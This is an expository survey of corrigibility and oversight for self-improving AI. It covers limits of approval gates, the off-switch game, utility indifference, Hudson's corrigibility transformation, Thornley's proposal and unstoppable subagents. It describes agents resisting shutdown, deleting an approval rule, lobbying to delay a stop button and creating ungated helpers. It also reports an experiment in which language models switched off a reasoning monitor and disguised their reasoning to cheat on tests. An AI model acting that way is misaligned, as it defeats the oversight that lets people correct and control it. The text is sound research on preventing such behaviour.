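The simplest way round the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker formal system. A system $T_1$ can prove that $T_0$ is sound if it is $T_0$ plus an axiom saying so, $T_2$ can do the same for $T_1$, and so on. An agent that starts with $T_{100}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_{99}$, but after 100 such steps the latest successor uses $T_0$ and cannot approve another. The successors may run faster, but each can prove less than its predecessor.

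Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to avoid this decline, described in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Each is an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. But trusting successors more can cause a different failure. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares found that simple approaches in their model either ran into the Löbian obstacle or let an agent put off an important task forever.

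The second failure is called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day. On the first day, it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can safely wait. Each later version reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button. According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest repairs make the agent's reasoning inconsistent, while weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

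In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a technical report on Vingean reflection by its researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents the problem as one part of ensuring that a rapidly self-improving system stays aligned with human interests. A related project set out to build this kind of reflection into HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. A comment in reviews published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2016 describes the work as "slow going" because of rough edges in HOL.

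Limiting what the successor can do is more practical. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code, which is close to having a protected core. The successor may search for proofs by any method, while an unchanged part of the system decides what to do with them.

Amin (2026) built a working example of this division in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*. It is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that lets the programs it runs change its rules. Each proposed change must come with a proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result, and a small, independent proof checker accepts or rejects the change. One accepted change gives a meaning to lists that start with a number, so that `(2 3 4)` multiplies the numbers and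 returns 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still returns 3. The checker rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

People trust this system's proof checker in advance rather than asking the system to prove it sound, and the checker stays the same while other things change. Even the policy for accepting changes can change, but only through a gate one level up. The approach works because "everything that worked before still gives the same result" is a precise statement about a small system. There is no comparably precise way to state that a new model will serve the company at least as well as the old one.

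### Probabilistic self-trust

Proof-based agents may also be the wrong model for modern AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objected in 2014 that the field owed its recent successes to a shift from logic to statistical learning. This objection is somewhat weaker now, because language models can write formal proofs, and Amin proposes using them to do so. But a language model doesn't choose its ordinary actions by proving that they are good, so a theory of how it could trust its successors has to deal with probabilities.

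Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can be 99% confident that its successor's conclusions are true without being able to prove it. But this confidence declines over many generations. If each successor has an independent 99% chance of being trustworthy, the chance that all 100 successors in a chain are trustworthy is about 37%.

Avoiding the theorem also doesn't show that such an agent will keep its properties. Demski and colleagues proved some first results of this kind. They study agents that use updateless decision theory, a rule under which an agent takes the action that it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In the most realistic of their theorems, a self-modification forces the agent to respond in a particular way to one later observation. They show that

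$$\mathbb{E}(u \mid \text{modify itself}) \;\le\; \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}(u \mid \text{take ordinary action } a)$$

so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The argument compares two situations. In one, the agent rewires itself. In the other, it only pretends to, and its later self happens to make the choice that the rewiring would have forced. The two are worth the same if the environment cares only about what the agent does. But the later self will already pick the best response it can find, so forcing its hand gains nothing.

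The assumptions are strong. A self-modification can change only one response and cannot cause further modifications. The agent must expect its present and later choices to fit together, and it must know how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note, relaxes the last assumption. In its analysis, an error in the agent's estimate carries over into the result without growing, but the agent achieves tiling only if its errors shrink to zero as it learns.

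Demski and colleagues see logical induction as the best starting point for something more realistic. Scott Garrabrant and others introduced it in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A logical inductor only has to avoid beliefs that a simple, quick betting strategy could exploit. Its beliefs don't have to be perfectly consistent, which would require unlimited computing time. Some of its useful properties concern reasoning about itself, which the theorem above takes for granted.

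But logical induction does not yet yield a tiling theorem. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done almost no computation, and an updateless agent relies on those early beliefs. Demski and colleagues list conditions that they conjecture would fix this, but expect even the improved results to be "woefully unrealistic".

Like the theorem about realistic agents, a tiling theorem would in any case hold just as well for an agent with a mistaken goal.

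### Rice's theorem and automatic gates

A separate program, rather than the agent itself, could judge the changes. Such a machine gate avoids the problem of self-trust, but Rice's theorem limits what it can do. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, such as "never publishes without approval", no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. A gate can easily check whether a script's text contains the word "publish", but it cannot determine for every possible script whether running it would publish anything.

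Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply this to gates on self-improvement. They call a gate sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. They prove that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete if it must handle every possible program and always reach a decision.

For any given gate, the proof constructs an update that the gate misjudges. Suppose the present agent scores 0 on a task, and the proposed update contains a copy of the gate's code, which it runs on itself. If the gate accepts, the update is designed to fail the task and score 0, so the gate has accepted an update that is no improvement. If the gate rejects, the update does the task and scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

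Moser and colleagues also rule out several apparent ways around this limit. A gate that uses random numbers and is wrong at most a third of the time cannot exist either, because a deterministic program could work through all the random outcomes and take the majority answer. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad update harder to find, but the update still exists. The same limit applies to a search program that only has to return one good update if the list of proposals contains any.

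A gate can be sound (accept no bad updates) by rejecting everything, or complete (accept every good update) by accepting everything. The Gödel machine is a useful compromise because it accepts only updates it can prove are good. If its proof system is sound, it accepts no bad updates, but Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many good ones.

Both guarantees hold again if the gate's task is limited, for example if it examines a fixed number of proposals and gives each program a fixed number of steps to finish a task. The gate can then run them all and pick an update that scores higher than the present agent. The trick update no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself and would run out of steps.

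But a higher score under a time limit may not be a real improvement. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of updates in which each one raises the time-limited score and lowers the true one. For example, an agent may be able to solve ten tasks, but none within the time limit. Each update makes it fast enough at one task to count but unable to solve another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. None of these updates involves an attempt to deceive the gate. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. Statistical tests of self-modifications have a related weakness, because they too measure a limited sample of what an agent does.

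### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) draw a much stronger conclusion from computability theory. They assume that a superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than any human, will contain a program that can run every program a universal Turing machine can run, on inputs that may be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating that program to find out what it will do, which they argue is impossible in theory as well as in practice.

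No method can always tell whether a program does harm. Take any program and add a harmful action that starts when the program finishes. The combined program does harm only if the first part finishes. A method that could always detect harm could therefore also tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The mathematics correctly shows that no method works for all programs, but this doesn't mean containment must fail. An overseer has to deal with only one system and can refuse to run anything it cannot verify. Engineers can also write programs in restricted languages that make proofs easier, or force programs to stop after a fixed time. Some proofs don't require simulating the program. For example, engineers can prove that a program never writes to a folder by showing that it has no instruction capable of doing so.

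Two works on self-improvement point out the limits of undecidability results. Schmidhuber notes that Rice's theorem concerns infinite ranges of cases, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. Moser and colleagues describe their theorems as worst-case results, which don't rule out useful gates in restricted settings.

The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues still partly applies to a general-purpose agent. A coding agent is useful largely because it can write and run almost any program, so each restriction that makes it easier to verify also removes something it could do. It is feasible to prove that the agent cannot write to one folder, but proving that it will never do harm would first require a definition of harm that a program could check, and no one has written one.

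### What a human decision adds

Moser and colleagues note that their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not a program that always finishes with an answer. But a reviewer who reads a patch still cannot settle questions that no program can settle, and an agent that could predict the reviewer's answer exactly could use the same trick on the reviewer as on a machine gate. Schmidhuber is right that people cannot supply a missing proof, but a human decision is useful for other reasons.

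The first is authority over the goal. A Gödel machine takes its utility function as an axiom, so it can prove that a change is better according to that function, but not that the function is right. If the coding agent's function counted only the number of releases, the agent might correctly prove that deleting the approval rule would raise that number. The company would still have to decide whether it wants more releases without the rule. A manager who rejects the change is partly deciding what the goal is, which a proof based on the old goal cannot do.

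A person can also supply a judgement that the agent did not produce. The agent's proofs depend on its axioms about the world. If those axioms leave out that the website handles customers' payments, every proof that an update is safe leaves it out too. A second program that checks the proofs will find mistakes in the reasoning but accept the incomplete axioms. A person who knows about the payments can object to the axioms.

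An outside judgement of this kind could extend the chain of ever weaker successors. An agent that has reached $T_0$ has no proof that would justify returning to a stronger system, but its overseers can still decide to trust one, on the same kind of evidence that leads mathematicians to trust their axioms. They might be wrong, and experiments are needed to find out how well people judge such changes. The judgement must also be independent of the agent. A reviewer who knows a change only from the agent's own summary can still approve or reject it, but is mostly judging what the agent chose to write.

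## Goals designed to accept human correction

Even an independent reviewer's judgement matters only if the agent leaves the gate in place. With an ordinary goal, the coding agent at the software company did better by deleting the approval rule (99) than by keeping it (80). Since about 2010, researchers have tried to write goals under which an agent able to disable its gate would gain nothing by doing so.

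### What a correctable agent has to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the word "corrigible" in *Corrigibility* for an agent that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. Under their definition, the agent must also not deceive or manipulate the programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it must stay correctable as it changes itself and builds other systems. Later definitions often require only that the agent has no incentive to prevent correction.

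To make the problem small enough for mathematics, Soares and colleagues studied an agent with a single shutdown button. Its programmers have a first attempt at its normal utility function, $U_N$, which may contain mistakes, and a second function, $U_S$, that favours shutting down. They want to combine the two into one function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
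2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It creates subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises $U_N$.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later stated the shutdown problem in much the same way, but without the condition about other agents.

The obvious design uses $U_N$ until somebody presses the button, then gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down. Suppose normal work is worth 100 to the agent. If the reward for shutting down is 20, the agent loses 80 from a press, so it will try to prevent one. If the reward is 150, the agent gains 50 from a press, so it will try to cause one. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it.

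Only a reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, and the right reward changes as the agent's prospects change. An agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery has a new reason to stay on.

### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI with uncertain motives and a person ready to destroy it with explosives. This threat doesn't restrain the AI, because it can try to take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, so that it would gain nothing by taking control of either.

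Soares and colleagues worked out a version for their button. If nobody presses it, the agent receives $U_N$. If somebody does, the agent receives $U_S$ plus a correction $f$ that depends on $a_1$, the action it took beforehand:

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a button press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same total utility with or without a press, whatever it does beforehand.

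If a block by the reviewer counts as a press, the coding agent's expected value with the gate rises from 80 to $0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 100$, compared with 99 without it. The agent therefore keeps the gate, and would do so even if deleting the rule lowered its expected value by almost nothing.

Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, such an agent chooses the action with the highest $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1]$, which means it plans as if nobody will press the button. Planning this way keeps the agent from trying to cause or prevent a press, but it also causes two failures.

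One problem is that the agent won't put any effort into making shutdown work. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes control software for heavy construction machinery. Making the machines halt on command takes a little effort and helps only after someone presses the shutdown button, so the agent doesn't do it. Adding a large penalty for runaway machinery to $U_S$ does not help, because the correction cancels the penalty. For the same reason, the coding agent would not take even a minute to make sure that its helpers obey a stop command.

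The other failure is called managing the news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then always mean heads, so the agent's formula gives the arm a value of 10, and the agent builds it. A more capable agent without access to its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that somebody shuts it down.

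Soares and colleagues thought that reasoning differently about hypothetical outcomes might fix the second failure. They considered the first harder to fix because it follows from the compensation. Even $U_S$ is difficult to write. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the site would keep the agent running for days. Soares and colleagues left the problem open and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

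### The off-switch game

Utility indifference makes pressing the off switch irrelevant to the agent. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead make the press informative about the human's utility, which the robot in their model tries to maximise without knowing exactly what it is. The robot can take an action worth an unknown amount $U_a$ to the human without consulting them, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

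Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that the human never errs:

$$\text{act: } 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2 \qquad \text{switch off: } 0 \qquad \text{wait: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

Waiting is best because the human lets the good action through and stops the bad one. The robot keeps its off switch because the switch helps it do what it is trying to do, with no need for compensation or a penalty. In general, its incentive to wait is

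$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\}$$

where $\pi(U_a)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U_a$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that $\Delta$ is never negative if the human allows exactly the actions that are not harmful on balance. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, even if it is nearly sure that the action is good.

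The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and on the human's competence, and the two are linked. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, waiting is then worth $6 - 14e$, so the robot still waits if the human is wrong up to 43% of the time. As the robot becomes more confident, it tolerates far fewer mistakes:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of its best alternative to waiting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
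|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 (switch off) | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 (act) | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 (act) | 9.9 | 2.0% |

A robot that is completely certain defers only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation would let an overconfident agent refuse to defer to a competent reviewer.

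For a robot whose beliefs about $U_a$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they derive

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ measures how much the human's readiness to allow an action rises with its value, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The robot gains by waiting only if it is uncertain enough and the human is discerning enough to outweigh that loss. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that the normal distribution and this particular model of human error are typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

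A robot with no idea what people want does not know which action to propose, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss from excess uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

The model also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information. Its creators acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. The coding agent, for instance, could publish a release to a few customers and watch for complaints instead of asking the reviewer.

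Soares and colleagues had a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. Programmers might tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, expecting to correct it by saying that they are dissatisfied. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. The programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction the goal, but the agent is uncertain only about what satisfies people.

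Thorstad is more optimistic, arguing that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could end badly, so an agent that gives some weight to human preferences has a reason to comply. Anyone who predicts that the agent would resist shutdown in a catastrophe has to assume that it is badly confused about those preferences or hardly cares about them, even after an emphatic warning. Thorstad considers this much stronger than assuming that the agent sometimes does things people don't want.

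Even so, the off-switch game assumes an agent that is already trying to satisfy human preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same assumption and treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game between a person and an AI assistant. Nobody yet knows how to give an agent that aim reliably, and correction matters most when an attempt to do so has failed.

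### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) offers a method for turning almost any goal, good or bad, into one that accepts correction. A developer designates channels for sending updates, which may change the agent's goal or shut it down. Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions are the same in the real world as in an imaginary one where these updates arrive but leave the agent's goal unchanged. The prospect of an update then makes no difference to what it does.

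In this model, the agent's goal is part of the world, so events can change the goal. Hudson contrasts this with Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's earlier proposal for "safely interruptible" agents, which works only under the dualistic assumption that the model leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals.

The transformation has three steps:

1. **A free refusal.** Every action $a$ comes in two versions. In $a_0$ the agent refuses any update that arrives during the action, and in $a_1$ it accepts. Refusing costs nothing.
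2. **A short-sighted reward.** The agent cares only about its immediate reward. For each action, this reward equals the total that the agent could expect under its original goal if it refused updates and went on pursuing that goal. It gets this reward whether or not it actually refuses.
3. **A bonus.** The agent gets a small extra reward, $\delta$, for choosing the version that accepts.

As a formula, the new reward for action $a_i$ in state $s$ is

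$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}(i = 1)$$

where $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the predicted total from the second step, and the last symbol is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses.

The right of refusal helps make the agent accept correction. If the agent can refuse updates without penalty, it has no reason to avoid them by other means, such as disabling a channel or deceiving a reviewer. The designers then only have to remove the incentive to refuse, which the second and third steps do, and don't have to list every other method of avoidance.

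The agent can still plan well with a short-sighted reward, because the prediction $Q_G$ already includes the long-term effects of each action. For example, an investment that pays off next year immediately receives a high score.

Hudson illustrates this with a gridworld, a simple simulated world made of square tiles. The agent has to reach a target, and on the way it must cross a tile that may send a shutdown request. A button off the direct route disables the requests. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10, or 9 after a detour to the button, that the tile sends a request 90% of the time, and that the bonus is 1:

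| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 1 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designers forbid refusal, its best option is to press the button. If they reward it for each shutdown, it may walk back and forth over the tile until a request comes. After the transformation, its best option is to go straight to the target and accept any request. It receives a bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so the bonus gives it no reason to provoke requests.

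Hudson's main theorem covers every "basic" goal, meaning one that does not value having a particular goal for its own sake. For such a goal $G$, the transformed goal $G_C$ is corrigible, and under one condition it also performs as well as the original:

$$V_{G,T}(s_G) = V_{G,T}(s_{G_C})$$

The left side is the value, measured by $G$, that an agent with the original goal can expect before the first update request, at time $T$. The right side is the same quantity for an agent with the transformed goal.

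The agent is corrigible because its reward uses only the refusing version of each action. Making updates ineffective doesn't change the numbers the agent compares, so its best actions stay the same. Equal performance requires each action to have the same consequences whatever the agent's goal, apart from effects on the goal itself. This condition could fail if people treat agents differently depending on their goals. Hudson expects such differences to favour the corrigible agent, since people are likely to cooperate with it more readily.

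The same construction also makes the agent let people interrupt an action partway through, which matters if the action is dangerous. The agent has no incentive to tamper with its own goal, because it receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so changing the goal can no longer raise that reward. The transformed goal meets four of the five conditions set by Soares and colleagues, and Hudson offers an extension for the remaining one, which concerns newly created agents.

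### Tests in gridworlds and on language models

Hudson's first experiment used a small neural network in a gridworld with two shutdown tiles, one on a designated channel and one not. Each sent a signal 90% of the time unless the agent had pressed the matching button. The intended behaviour was to disable the undesignated tile but leave the designated one alone and obey it. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times. These are the results when only the designated tile was active:

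| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Pressed the button to disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 8% | 86% | 0% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 8% | 84% | 0% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 83% | 0% |
| No ability to refuse | 2% | 0% | 80% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 92% | 0% | 0% |

With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, and no other agent did so in more than 10%. When the designated tile was off, the transformed agent reached the target every time.

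The agent that could not refuse shutdown requests most resembles an agent behind an enforced approval gate. It had to obey any request that reached it, so it usually stopped the requests from coming.

In the second experiment, the agent earned points for picking ripe and unripe fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit from then on. The goal was an agent that would ignore the supervision and accept the update. The transformed agent accepted it in 95% to 98% of runs, depending on how much fruit there was, while the standard agent accepted it in about 5%. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful (96%) but less well where it was scarce (74%). The agent that could not refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit, and in the environment with the most fruit it received the update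 in only 30% of runs.

The third experiment tested three language models: Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each received 64 coding problems whose tests no honest solution could pass, along with instructions to cheat. A monitor, also a language model, read their reasoning, and the prompt warned that their code would not run if the monitor detected an intention to cheat. Some prompts also explained how to switch the monitor off.

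When the stated goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, the models switched off the monitor in 73% of cases (100% for GLM-5-Turbo, 88% for Kimi-K2.5 and 33% for GPT-OSS-120B). Hudson then replaced that goal with a description of the transformed goal, which told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to disable it. The overall rate fell to 1%. Attempts by the models to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. Kimi-K2.5 made nearly all of the original attempts.

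The drop from 73% to 1% is weak evidence for the theory, because the new prompt told the models to leave the monitor on. Hudson did not test a prompt that only forbade switching it off, so the result may show only that the models follow instructions. The drop in disguised reasoning is more interesting, because the new prompt did not forbid disguise and the general instructions still described it as helpful. A model that acts as though the monitor will be off has nothing to hide, which is how the transformation should work. But none of the three models was trained on a transformed reward, so how well the method works in training a language model remains unknown.

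### What the transformation leaves open

The agent avoids other ways of blocking updates because they set back its goal more than refusing does. If one doesn't set back its goal at all, the agent has no reason to avoid it. Suppose the coding agent can reorganise the company's settings in two equally quick ways, one of which happens to delete the approval rule. Under the transformed goal, both are equally good. Hudson therefore advises developers to make sure that disrupting the update system always sets back the agent's goal at least slightly.

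A useful action can also block updates as a side effect. If a version of the action that deletes the rule is slightly quicker, the agent will prefer it, even though it has no interest in avoiding approval. Hudson acknowledges this problem and suggests combining the method with incentives for cautious behaviour.

Corrigibility covers only the designated channels. In the first gridworld, the intended agent disables the other shutdown tile, since an undesignated signal could be an accident or an attack. At the software company, an engineer who sees a faulty release and pulls a network cable might be using an undesignated channel. The company would have to decide in advance which emergency measures count as designated channels. It would also have to guard those channels, because the agent accepts any update that comes through them. Hudson warns that someone could use these channels to turn a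 beneficial AI system towards narrow private interests.

The method also depends on predicting $Q_G$ well, because nobody can calculate it exactly in a complex setting. A second part of the network, the critic, has to learn to make these predictions. A critic rewarded for accuracy might steer the agent towards actions that are easy to predict, so Hudson proposes making two critics compete so that neither gains from influencing the agent's choice. Also, the theorem describes an agent that pursues the transformed goal, but a network trained on that goal may learn something else. Hudson argues that such training should still encourage corrigible behaviour, because it always rewards accepting an update more than refusing one, but does not claim to know for certain what a network will learn.

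### Thornley's equal-length comparisons

Thornley takes a different approach, which is to change which outcomes an agent compares. Thornley starts from a theorem that, as Thorstad explains, rests on six assumptions about the agent's preferences. Under these assumptions, an agent that expects to do better with its shutdown button unpressed will reliably prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that expects to do better with the button pressed will reliably press it. The agent does neither only if it expects to do exactly as well either way, and any small gain on one side breaks that tie.

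One proposal is to train agents that have no preference between histories of different lengths, where length means the time until shutdown. This lack of preference is more robust than indifference because it persists when one of the histories is improved. The agent is still useful because it can prefer one history to another of the same length.

Suppose an agent finishes 4 tasks if it shuts down today and 8 if it shuts down tomorrow. If it allows shutdown, it will probably stop today, with probability 0.9. Resisting would cut that probability to 0.1 but take the time of one task. An ordinary agent compares the expected totals:

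$$\text{allow: } 0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 8 = 4.4 \qquad\qquad \text{resist: } 0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 7 = 6.6$$

An ordinary agent in this example resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares allowing shutdown with resisting it separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing it scores 4 against 3 if the shutdown comes today, and 8 against 7 if it comes tomorrow. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent doesn't resist. It behaves like a person who is certain that nothing can change the date of their death.

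Thorstad describes a 2026 test in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in gridworlds where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The agents learned to choose shorter and longer runs almost equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

Thorstad objects that this measure hides a drawback. In one gridworld, an agent has two steps, or five if it presses a button, and the extra steps let it collect more coins. A standard agent presses the button, but an agent with no preference about the length of the run presses it only half the time, and would still do so only half the time if the longer run offered a thousand more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

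Hudson agrees about this drawback and adds that the proposal does not guarantee corrigibility. When the agent considers the longer history, in which it survives a shutdown command, it treats its survival as certain even if the chance is tiny. It may therefore put real effort into plans for a future it will almost certainly not have.

Thornley had already replied to similar worries by arguing that, in real use, nearly every action leaves some chance of each possible length of time before shutdown, so the agent would not choose at random and could still make long-term investments. Thornley accepts that ignoring the odds of shutdown can make an agent reckless. For example, an agent might steal \$2 rather than earn \$1, even though the theft will almost certainly lead to its shutdown and cost its user a likely \$100 the next day. Thornley replies that the agent would still let people shut it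 down, and they could then retrain it not to steal. This reply works for mistakes that people can repair, but not for a first mistake that does lasting damage.

Hudson's proposal preserves performance but needs a refusal option and accurate predictions of what would happen if the agent refused. Thornley's needs neither and has a simpler training target, but it makes the agent ignore how its actions affect the chance of shutdown, even when that chance matters to the people it works for.

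### Whether such an agent would still need an enforced gate

The case for relying on an agent's goal is that a gate can only block the routes its designers thought of. Soares and colleagues considered it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, since a more intelligent system might find a way round any barrier. Hudson's gridworld shows this on a small scale: the agent that could not refuse shutdown pressed the button in 80% of runs. An agent with a corrigible goal would not look for a way round. As an extreme example, *defining corrigible and useful goals*, a forum post about the transformation, describes an AI system that cares only about making paperclips and is partway through taking over the world, but would still stop if someone said "please stop".

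A corrigible agent carries on until someone corrects it, whereas a gate holds an action back until a person approves it. If a coding agent publishes a release that exposes customers' payment details, correcting the agent an hour later does not undo the leak. Hudson makes the same point about harm that occurs before anyone can request an update. The agent in the off-switch game does ask first, but only while it is uncertain enough and trusts the reviewer enough.

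Nobody can yet confirm that a trained model has a corrigible goal. A company can test whether its software blocks an unapproved release, but it can't tell from a model's weights whether the model will accept correction in new situations. Good behaviour in tests is limited evidence if the model can recognise a test.

An enforced gate can also undermine the transformation, because the method assumes that refusing shutdown works. If the software shuts the agent down whatever it chooses, and the agent predicts this, then going directly to the target while "refusing" is worth 1 in the earlier table instead of 10. Pressing the button is worth 9, so it becomes the best choice again. To avoid this, the agent would have to keep judging its actions by what would happen if refusal worked, perhaps using predictions it learned in a setting where it could refuse.

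If developers can manage this, the two protections make up for each other's weaknesses. A gate that is hard to remove creates the disincentive that Hudson's method requires, and an agent with a corrigible goal won't try to remove it. Until someone can verify such a goal, the gate has to hold even against an agent that would gain by removing it.

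## Agents that create, direct and review other agents

Even if the coding agent at the software company cannot remove its approval gate, the gate checks only what that agent does. The agent might start a helper that has no gate, pass work to a helper with wider permissions, or send its changes to another agent for approval. In each case, a release can reach customers without a person approving it and without the coding agent breaking any rule that applies to it.

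### Building a subagent that people can stop

A corrigible agent should create only agents that also obey shutdown commands. The designs that Soares and colleagues studied did not meet this condition. Holtman (2020) tried to repair them in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* and tested the result in a simulated car factory. In each time step, the agent running the factory can build 10 petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or 10 electric cars, worth 1 point each. After six steps, people decide that petrol cars were a mistake and press a button, and from then on the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car. The agent can also build one fewer car and use the effort to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

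Without any correction, the agent lobbies to delay the pressing of its stop button. Holtman's correction works much like utility indifference. The agent loses no utility when someone presses the button, so it stops lobbying.

Holtman next lets the agent build a second assembly line, run by a subagent, that makes only petrol cars. The subagent can be one of two kinds, which cost the same. One kind stops when the main agent sends it a signal. The other cannot process the signal and keeps building petrol cars whatever happens.

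| Main agent | Subagent it builds | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | stoppable | lobbies for delay |
| Full correction | either, since it is indifferent | none |
| Full correction and a penalty for bad prospects after a press | stoppable | none |
| 90% of the correction | stoppable | lobbies a little |

The uncorrected agent avoids the unstoppable line out of self-interest, because it foresees that the line will lose 20 points per step after someone presses the button. The full correction removes this motive by making the agent plan as if nobody will press the button. The agent then has no reason to prefer either line, since both build the same cars at the same price.

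Holtman's remedy is a penalty of 10,000 points that applies whenever the agent's prospects after a press would fall below 5. With an unstoppable line, the main agent would earn 10 points per step from electric cars while the line lost 20. The penalty would therefore apply, so the agent builds the stoppable line instead. The penalty doesn't depend on when the press comes, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

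The remedy fails for a subagent that builds only petrol engines. The rewards after a button press count only finished cars, so building more engines doesn't reduce them, and none of the agents in the table has a reason to make the engine line stoppable. At the software company, a stop rule that counted only published releases would likewise not cover a helper that kept renting servers.

Holtman considers several ways to close this gap. Designers could penalise every unstoppable subagent, but they would first have to define "stopped" and "originally created by the agent" without loopholes. Society could ensure that components with a built-in stop function are always the cheapest to buy. An agent may also already have an incentive to keep control of its subagents, because it doesn't know which tasks it will need them for later. Holtman's proofs assume that this incentive is strong enough, so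 the claim that the design meets the condition about subagents depends on an expectation about how advanced agents will behave.

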